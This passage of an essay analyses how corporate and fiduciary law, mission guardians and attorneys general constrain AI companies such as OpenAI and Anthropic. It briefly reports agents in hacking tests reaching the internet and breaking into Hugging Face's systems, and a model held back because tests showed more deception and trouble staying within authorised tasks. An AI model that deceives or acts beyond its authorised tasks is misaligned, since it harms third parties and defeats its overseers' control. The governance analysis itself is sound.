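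Boine instead proposes that companies owe loyalty to society as well as to the user. This takes other people's interests into account, but a company with two beneficiaries can defend almost any decision by citing whichever one it helps. It would be clearer to rank the duties, so that a company must first avoid serious harm to others and then, within that limit, put its users' interests ahead of its own. The engineering codes of ethics already put the public first.

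The ranking would also have to cover data. Under the Stanford proposal, a company could use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consented to more. A strict reading would let a user who was attacking a hospital's computers refuse a search of her agent's logs for signs of the attack. A statute could avoid this by allowing companies to search for serious harm to others without consent, but forbidding them to use what they find for advertising or sales.

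## What company directors owe to shareholders, to a mission and to the public

If AI companies owed their users a duty of loyalty, their directors would have the final say on how much money to give up to obey it. Directors can fire the chief executive, cancel a project or delay a release. They are also fiduciaries themselves, and whom they must serve depends mainly on the state where the company is incorporated and on its legal form. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

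### Three kinds of Delaware corporation

Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) compares a nonprofit to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money to save a library. She can deduct her costs from the donations, but the rest must go to the library.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a wider purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each has a separate body meant to protect its mission.

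| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what directors serve | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, affected people and a stated public benefit | The purpose in its charter |
| What they may weigh | Anything they can rationally connect to shareholders' interests | All three, without having to put any of them first | Money only as a means to the purpose |
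| Who can sue | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Shareholders, but only those with a large enough stake can challenge the balance | Mainly the state attorney general |
| What a court will review | Conflicts of interest, bad faith and irrational decisions | Much the same | Conflicts of interest, bad faith and spending outside the purpose |

OpenAI's test materially affected Hugging Face, so the directors of a public benefit corporation in OpenAI's position should give some weight to the interests of companies like Hugging Face. But Hugging Face could not sue them for failing to do so, because under the statute directors owe no duty to those whose interests they must balance.

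Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company valued at $1 trillion, the threshold is therefore about $20 billion before it lists and $2 million afterwards. The investors who could meet the higher threshold would mostly be founders, large funds and big technology companies, and they often have the most to gain from speed. A pension fund that cared about safety could easily meet the lower one.

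The fund would probably still lose. A court must accept the balance the directors struck if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict. Even if the fund won, it could seldom collect damages from the directors. Most large Delaware companies waive their directors' personal liability for carelessness. They cannot waive it for disloyalty or bad faith, but under the statute a failure to balance is normally neither if the director had no conflict.

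A company can choose stricter rules by writing into its charter that a failure to balance counts as disloyalty. The charter can also require the company to publish its report on the public benefit and have an outside body certify its performance. Without those requirements, the directors need only report to shareholders every two years, against goals and standards they set themselves. Latsonas adds that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what balancing requires.

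### The freedom to be careful

The business judgment rule usually allows directors of an ordinary company to put safety ahead of profit without breaking the law. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. If a shareholder can't disprove this or show a conflict of interest, the court will uphold any decision with a rational business purpose. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reprints a 2013 ruling that explains the underlying distinction between how directors ought to behave and how closely a court will examine their behaviour.

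Suppose a board delays a new model by a month, which costs the company $200 million. The directors think releasing it now has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $6 billion, an expected loss of $300 million. A shareholder's expert puts the chance at 2% and the expected loss at only $120 million. The court lets the delay stand without deciding which estimate is right.

Directors may also consider how their decisions affect people outside the company. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a suit by a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team. The team's president had refused to install floodlights for night games, partly because he feared they would spoil the neighbourhood. The judges thought a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team too. An AI company's directors could make a similar argument for preventing almost any serious accident, since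 it would drive away customers and make regulation more likely.

The board can also remove an executive who takes too many risks. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a board's decision to suspend and then fire Arthur T. Demoulas, the long-serving chief executive of the supermarket chain Market Basket. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) concludes that strong financial results do not protect a chief executive from dismissal. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* notes that the business judgment rule applied even during a feud between the family's shareholders.

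But directors may be unable to use their legal powers. When an earlier board fired Demoulas in 2014, employees walked out and customers boycotted the shops until he bought out his relatives and returned. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, staff brought him back by threatening to leave. Shareholders can also vote out directors they consider too cautious.

The law also sets some limits. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) say managers have broad discretion to start or abandon product lines and take risks, except where there are conflicts of interest or fundamental transactions such as mergers. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company for cash must generally seek the best price. In 2010 a Delaware court also ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, who had adopted a takeover defence to protect the website's culture of public service and said openly that they were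 not trying to increase the company's value for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom in both situations. For example, they could accept a lower offer from a careful buyer.

The business judgment rule protects a reckless board nearly as well as a careful one. If the directors in the example believed the expert's 2% estimate, they could still release the model at once, because a delay would cost the company more than the $120 million it could expect to save by waiting. Suppose the accident would also cause $54 billion of damage that the company would not have to pay for. The expected harm to outsiders would be more than $1 billion, and the directors of an ordinary company would have no general fiduciary duty to take it into account.

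### Listeria at Blue Bell

Courts look more closely at whether directors tried to find out what was happening in the company. Under the duty of oversight, set out in the 1996 Delaware ruling *Caremark*, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. For two decades, shareholders who sued under this duty nearly always lost.

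Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream, changed that. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders' stakes, and a shareholder sued the directors and two executives.

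His complaint described years of warnings. Inspectors had found condensation dripping into cartons and a spider's web near the ingredients. The company's tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes from those years did not mention it. The board heard about sanitation once in 2014, when an executive said that an audit had gone well. The board first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the first recall, and left the response to management.

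A lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell did have safety controls and that the shareholder's real complaint was that they had failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision. Food safety was central to a company with one product, yet on the shareholder's account the board had no committee responsible for it, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it. If so, the directors had made no effort to inform themselves, which counts as bad faith and therefore as a breach of their duty of loyalty. The usual waiver of directors' liability does not cover bad faith.

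The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead, and at that stage judges must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The trial, the first of an oversight claim, took place in February and March 2026. By then the former chief executive had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and the original plaintiff had died. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about how the company reported problems had surprised the court.

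### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let the oversight claim proceed. As in the Blue Bell case, the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for safety, did not discuss safety regularly and did not require managers to report on it. They also said the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. Zurn called that crash a "red flag" that the directors had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021).

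The directors settled that November for $237.5 million. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) reports that one of the lead plaintiffs called it the largest settlement of an oversight case in Delaware's history. But insurers paid all of it, and it was only about 1% of the more than $20 billion the crashes had cost Boeing.

The settlement money went to Boeing, minus the lawyers' fees. Shareholders bring this kind of suit on the company's behalf because, legally, the directors have wronged the company. The passengers' families received nothing from the settlement and had to bring their own claims.

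The non-financial terms may matter more than the payment. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that Boeing agreed to add a director with experience of aviation or safety. Boeing also promised an ombudsperson for engineers who work at the company on behalf of the federal aviation regulator, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. The reforms did not end Boeing's safety problems, since a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

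### Oversight at a frontier AI company

Foley's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* points out that the duty reaches private companies too, since Blue Bell's shares did not trade on an exchange. A company that makes little besides AI models also depends on one kind of product, like Blue Bell. Its directors would be unwise to go without a safety committee, regular time for safety on the board's agenda, and safety reports that managers must send whether the news is good or bad.

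If OpenAI's executives did not pass on the two employees' warning about poor monitoring, it reached management but not the board, like Blue Bell's listeria results. Directors who receive such a warning have to respond, because knowingly ignoring it would itself breach their duty. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of staff reports, which will make it harder for directors to say that nobody told them.

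A shareholder would still struggle to win a case over the break-in. OpenAI already had a board safety and security committee, and having a committee that works badly is very different from having none. The duty also covers only what reaches the board, so it would not have helped the leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July.

Directors' duty of oversight is strongest where the company has legal obligations for them to monitor. A law firm's analysis of another ruling concludes that shareholders cannot use oversight claims to second-guess business decisions that turn out badly (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Directors could describe the release of a risky model as a business decision, but not a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires their company to follow. A specific safety law therefore binds the company directly and also gives directors a reason to check that managers obey it.

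Because the company recovers the money, the duty does little about harm to outsiders. Suppose an accident caused $100 million in damage and the company paid $10 million of it. If the directors had ignored every warning, the suit would cover the company's own $10 million loss and any business it lost, but not the other $90 million. Insurers would probably pay whatever the directors owed, so the directors might suffer only embarrassment and the loss of their seats.

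Boards can also protect themselves with paperwork. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) advises that directors are rarely liable if their committees receive reports on critical risks, respond appropriately and document it. This is sound advice and much better than what happened at Blue Bell, but a board could appear to follow it by recording in its minutes that it had received a long report that nobody had read.

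Shareholders must learn what the board knew before they can sue. Boeing's shareholders did so by using a right to inspect company records, and K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits that right with making the case possible. Delaware has since restricted it, partly because oversight claims were increasing and some large companies were leaving for other states. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had already moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, and Bloomberg Government reports that plaintiffs there must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law.

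### A fiduciary duty to humanity

Since the existing duties protect outsiders only indirectly, some people want directors to owe a duty to outsiders as well. OpenAI already says in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promises to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Boine's proposal would make AI companies owe loyalty to society. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would require directors of every company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Employees would elect at least 40% of the board.

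Whether such a duty would change anything depends on whom exactly it protects, how a court would recognise a breach and who could sue.

"Humanity" is a very difficult beneficiary for directors to serve because people's interests conflict. Releasing a medical model six months early might save some patients but expose other people to a cyberattack. Trustees face a smaller version of this problem when a widow wants income and her children want the capital to grow, but they have only a few beneficiaries and a trust document that says what each should get. Charity law offers a better model because a charity can serve a purpose without naming the people who will benefit. "Preventing our models from causing mass casualties" would be a much clearer purpose than "benefiting humanity."

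Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as OpenAI's can bind anyone. He contrasts it with the duty in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case. Salmon and Meinhard had jointly leased a building. When the landlord offered Salmon a larger lease, he took it without telling Meinhard, and the court held that he had broken his duty. Judge Benjamin Cardozo demanded "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". The court could be that strict because there was one partner, one opportunity and one thing Salmon should obviously have done. A judge asked whether releasing a model was disloyal to eight billion people would have no comparable facts to rely on. She could more easily decide whether directors had read the test results, heard from staff who objected and recorded why they went ahead.

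The hardest problem is probably deciding who could sue. If anyone could, rivals would use the courts to delay one another's models and learn one another's secrets. Allowing only shareholders to sue would leave enforcement of the duty to people who might profit from its breach. In Britain, for example, directors have had to consider their company's effect on the community and the environment since 2006, but people in the community cannot sue them for failing to.

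State attorneys general are the obvious alternative because they already enforce the duties of charities. Latsonas reports that the attorneys general of Delaware and California won commitments from OpenAI after raising the possibility of blocking its restructuring. He thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if the company abandoned its mission. Her authority is strongest over the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, because under the statute on public benefit corporations only shareholders can enforce directors' duty to balance profit with other interests. Attorneys general also have many other priorities, and Delaware's budget relies heavily on fees from companies that could move elsewhere.

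### Answerable to everyone, or to no one

Critics of these proposals argue that managers who must serve everyone can't be held accountable by anyone. The lawyer Adolf Berle made this objection in 1932, when he feared that managers would simply become more powerful if they stopped working for shareholders before anyone had designed enforceable duties to others. For example, a chief executive who wants to release a model early can cite the patients it will help, and one who wants to hold it back because a rival's product has embarrassed her can cite the danger. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas he worried that managers of public benefit corporations can already cite competing aims to avoid scrutiny.

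The objection is strong, but it overstates how accountable ordinary companies are. The business judgment rule already lets directors justify almost any honest decision as good for shareholders in the long run. Shareholders discipline directors mostly through their power to vote them out and to sell their shares, and a duty to the public need not take either power away. Supporters of such a duty would have to explain who gives the public a comparable power.

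They could also rank the duties, as a law on loyalty to users could. Under one such ranking, directors could not approve a test or release they had good reason to think posed a serious danger to outsiders, but would otherwise be free to pursue profit.

Even a duty that nobody can enforce might help a cautious director persuade the rest of the board. But it would add little to her legal protection, because the business judgment rule already covers most cautious decisions.

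When a dispute over a trust affects unborn children, a judge can appoint a guardian to represent them. A legislature could create a similar office for people whom AI might seriously harm, with the right to read a company's safety reports and to ask a court to stop a test. Unlike Boeing's shareholders, the office could go to court before anyone had died. The legislature could let only that office sue, to keep out the company's rivals, and could pay for it through a compulsory levy, as public companies pay for the PCAOB's inspections of their auditors.

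## Mission duties in practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

No legislature has created an office to represent people whom AI might harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried the more modest step of giving a separate body, or mission guardian, power over the company's board and the job of protecting the company's mission. OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit that appoints all the company's directors, while Anthropic's is a trust that elects most of them.

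### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity in its 2018 charter, and the company warned investors that the mission came before profit.

The charter also contains one unusually concrete promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most valuable work better than people. If another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

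On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, safety was reportedly part of the reason. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

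Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk. A duty to humanity did not remove that incentive. It also gave employees who cared about safety no good way to tell whether safety was at stake, because the board said so little about its reasons.

### What the attorneys general obtained

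In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop this. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. After reviewing the plan for about a year, the two offices let a revised version go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 commitments. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

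| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing, beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Safety and security decisions, and who becomes a director |
| Who would govern AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
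| Promise to stop and help a rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's share of very large profits | Everything above a cap | No special share | A 26% stake, and more shares if the company grows enough |

The most important commitment is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Directors of other public benefit corporations must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a board deciding whether to delay a model for a month, the directors would ignore the company's $200 million loss and count the $54 billion of possible damage to outsiders. They could still consider the patients who would have to wait for a useful model, because patients are part of humanity.

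The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors receive.

The extent of these powers is unclear. Not For Private Gain reports that an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently describes the committee's powers before the restructuring. The rule that only the mission counts does not explicitly cover lobbying, although a company could do a lot of harm by lobbying against a safety law. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

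The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want fast growth. In October 2025, its stake was worth about $130 billion and the whole company about $500 billion. It will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would require the company to be worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee's release decisions. The conflict is milder than an executive's, since the money would go to charitable work, but a director could sincerely decide that tens of billions of dollars for medical research justified a slightly riskier release.

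### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board three years later, sued in 2024. He argued that his early exchanges with Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use money for a charitable purpose, and that the two men had broken it and enriched themselves. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to send $150 billion in damages to charity.

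After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, which implies that they thought the three years had begun by 2021 at the latest. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as too late. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline passed is a question of fact.

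The court therefore never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI's leaders had breached one. OpenAI won without the court approving how it changed from a nonprofit into a business. If an attorney general sued over the mission, the judge would have to consider these questions afresh.

### How the safety committee has used its powers

The trial also produced some of the best public evidence about the committee. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times. He said that nobody had pushed back.

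Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives send it. But Not For Private Gain points out that nobody has disclosed when the two delays happened or why. Each could have been a week's wait for missing data or a six-month wait for a new safeguard. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because executives may respect the committee or it may never have asked them to give up much.

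OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

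Holding back a flagship product is better evidence of caution than a written promise, because the delay costs money. The delay is weaker evidence that the mission duty works, because OpenAI had been in the news all summer over the Hugging Face break-in, and a company with no mission might have been just as careful. It is also unclear whether the committee required the delay or management alone decided to wait.

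Not For Private Gain was much more critical of how OpenAI had staffed its oversight. When the group published its review in September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also a director of the company. The nonprofit's board is supposed to remove company directors who neglect the mission, but because the two boards have almost the same members, those members would mostly have to remove themselves.

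The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. Ten months into that year, it had not named one. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to have a profile on OpenAI's website.

The nonprofit had hired people to help it give money away, but the group found no public evidence that it had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors. Without staff of their own, they must depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them, much as Jack Gillum depended on his engineers when he sealed drawings he had not checked.

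The group also noticed that OpenAI now has two sets of safety rules. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and with European rules. This framework deals largely with models that OpenAI releases, so it is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework, which also covers models used only inside the company. The new framework also makes consulting outside testers optional. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework, so the weaker set of promises has the clearest legal force.

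OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, the first due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to explain which decisions count as safety decisions, what staff the committee has, and how the company tells it about incidents. The group also asked whether the nonprofit would keep its powers if OpenAI went public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

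### The committee and the Hugging Face break-in

By September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew that agents had reached the internet in May, or whether anyone consulted it before the tests resumed on 7 July. It had said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

If nobody told the committee, OpenAI mainly needs a rule about which alarms must be reported to the committee. Kolter has the right to see whatever the company's directors see, but that would not have helped if the directors had seen nothing. If the committee did know and let the tests resume, the problem is more serious, because people with a duty only to the mission would have been no more careful than the executives.

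The mission duty binds directors, not the staff who were on call on 27 June, so it may have been too remote to affect the decisions that mattered. However, the committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could presumably have demanded better isolation for hacking tests if it had known there was a problem.

If the directors failed in their duty to the mission, either attorney general could take them to court. The attorneys general are in a good position to find out about such a failure, because senior executives must meet with staff from their offices at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must do so twice a year.

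### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and could plan its mission oversight more deliberately than OpenAI had. They set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust is meant to hold directors accountable for balancing profit and public benefit, especially when Anthropic's decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

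Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes how the Trust works. The Trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), it currently elects four of the seven, though one of those seats requires an extra approval. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve renewable one-year terms, and choose their fellow trustees and successors.

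The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the Trust first became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore much less tested than OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the guardian chooses | All | Four of seven |
| What directors weigh on safety | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders' money and the interests of people affected |
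| Are the guardians also directors of the company? | Nearly all of them | No, the trustees are a separate body |
| Guardian's power over a release | Can halt it | Must approve certain risk reports |
| Outsiders who can enforce the arrangement | Two attorneys general | Shareholders with a very large stake |

OpenAI's directors have the stricter duty, but they mostly supervise themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but the directors they choose may trade some safety for profit. A company that combined OpenAI's duty with Anthropic's separate trustees would have a stronger guardian than either company has now.

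The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its S-1. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' careers mostly support his view. The trustees may still be good at picking directors, but they would need expert help to judge how dangerous a model is.

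### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share pays them nothing, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

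Public shareholders share the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold a class of stock with no general vote. This arrangement protects Anthropic from an investor who buys a large stake to speed up releases. It also means public shareholders who wanted more caution could not outvote the founders.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, and the Class F share lets them keep their votes when they do. The donations should reduce their personal incentive to move quickly, but by less than it may appear, because a founder with 240 million shares would still keep 48 million, worth about $4 billion at the price the public paid.

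### Who can delay a release

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

Management makes the main decisions about releases. The AI standards expert Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

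The exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. It makes sense to require more approvals for this argument than for others, because every company in a race can make it about its rivals, and all of them can then release models that none would release alone. But management would probably be the first to judge how heavily its case relied on the argument, so it might not always ask for approval.

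Rohan Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay to test whether they can afford to be careful. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $17 billion over 90 days. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover that amount more than six times over without any revenue.

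Financial pressure is therefore unlikely to force Anthropic to release a dangerous model in the next year. The risk is greater in the longer term because the company has about $900 billion in total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and can pay for them only if sales keep growing quickly.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) completed its public offering on 20 November, in which it and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. In the S-1, Anthropic warned buyers about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and told them that its directors had to weigh more than shareholders' financial interests. It also explained that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. On voting, it stated that holders of the publicly traded shares "generally will not be able to affect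 the outcome of any matter".

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A board that believes this will find it very hard to pause that work, whatever its legal duties.

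The wording of a filing like this can affect directors' later decisions. Investors who bought shares after being warned that safety might cost them a great deal would have little reason to complain if it did. If the filing understated that cost, they could more plausibly argue after an expensive delay that the company had misled them. Anthropic's directors would probably win such a case, but the prospect of a lawsuit might still make them hesitate.

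Outside shareholders who wanted more caution would have trouble enforcing the Trust's terms. Rohan Sharma reports that to sue, they must have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging from Lichtenberg's figures. If half of them belonged to that group, the required stake would cost about $70 billion at the offer price. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders with a far smaller stake can sue over how its directors balance profit and public benefit, though that claim would be very hard to win.

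The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement. This should be enough if the trustees are being ignored. If the trustees stopped caring about the mission, only the company, the founders' group or a very large investor could enforce it.

### How Ben & Jerry's directors lost

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that a strong guardian can defeat its own purpose. Gioino describes the paper and interviewed Fried about it.

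When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on that mission. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever.

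In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company the right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' attempt to end those sales led to their becoming permanent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company, so the directors could no longer impose such costs on it.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman thought he could not be trusted to run the company safely. He still runs it, while most of those directors and several safety-minded researchers have left.

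He prefers Anthropic's Trust because, when he and Reiter wrote, a supermajority of investors could end it and remove the directors it had appointed. He expects trustees who know this to back down before a disagreement becomes a crisis. If Unilever had been able to remove Ben & Jerry's directors, they might never have made their announcement. The Israeli licence would then have continued for a while on ordinary terms, which the directors would have preferred to what happened.

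The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had guardians able to override investors, and one of those is Anthropic. Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, but its attempt to buy a large health business also upset investors in that period. At OpenAI, the staff defeated the guardians, and an investor veto would not have changed what the staff wanted.

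Ben & Jerry's directors also made a decision that had obvious costs for Unilever and no financial benefit. A guardian that prevents a serious AI accident may save investors a lot of money, although they may never know that it did.

### Whether an override leaves the Trust powerless

Fried thinks the override works because the trustees will back off when investors strongly oppose them. Critics of the Trust object to this deference to investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not then published the Trust's terms, so outsiders did not know how large a majority could overrule it, or whether a few big investors would be enough.

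Lawyers who worked on the Trust defended the override as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority would grow over time, so that the Trust became harder to overrule as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

A high threshold protects the Trust in small disputes. If its directors delayed a model by a month and this lowered the company's value by 0.5%, few investors would bother to organise a vote. If the directors permanently withheld a model that accounted for half of the company's value, investors would stand to recover about $700 billion at the offer price, and they would probably organise quickly.

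But the most dangerous models may also be the most valuable. An agent skilled enough to break into other companies' computers is probably also very good at programming. The Trust would then have the least power when its judgement mattered most. Fried could reply that a guardian without an override would also lose such a dispute, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and might do more damage in the process. He may well be right, but that is an argument against relying on any guardian for the largest decisions, however it is designed.

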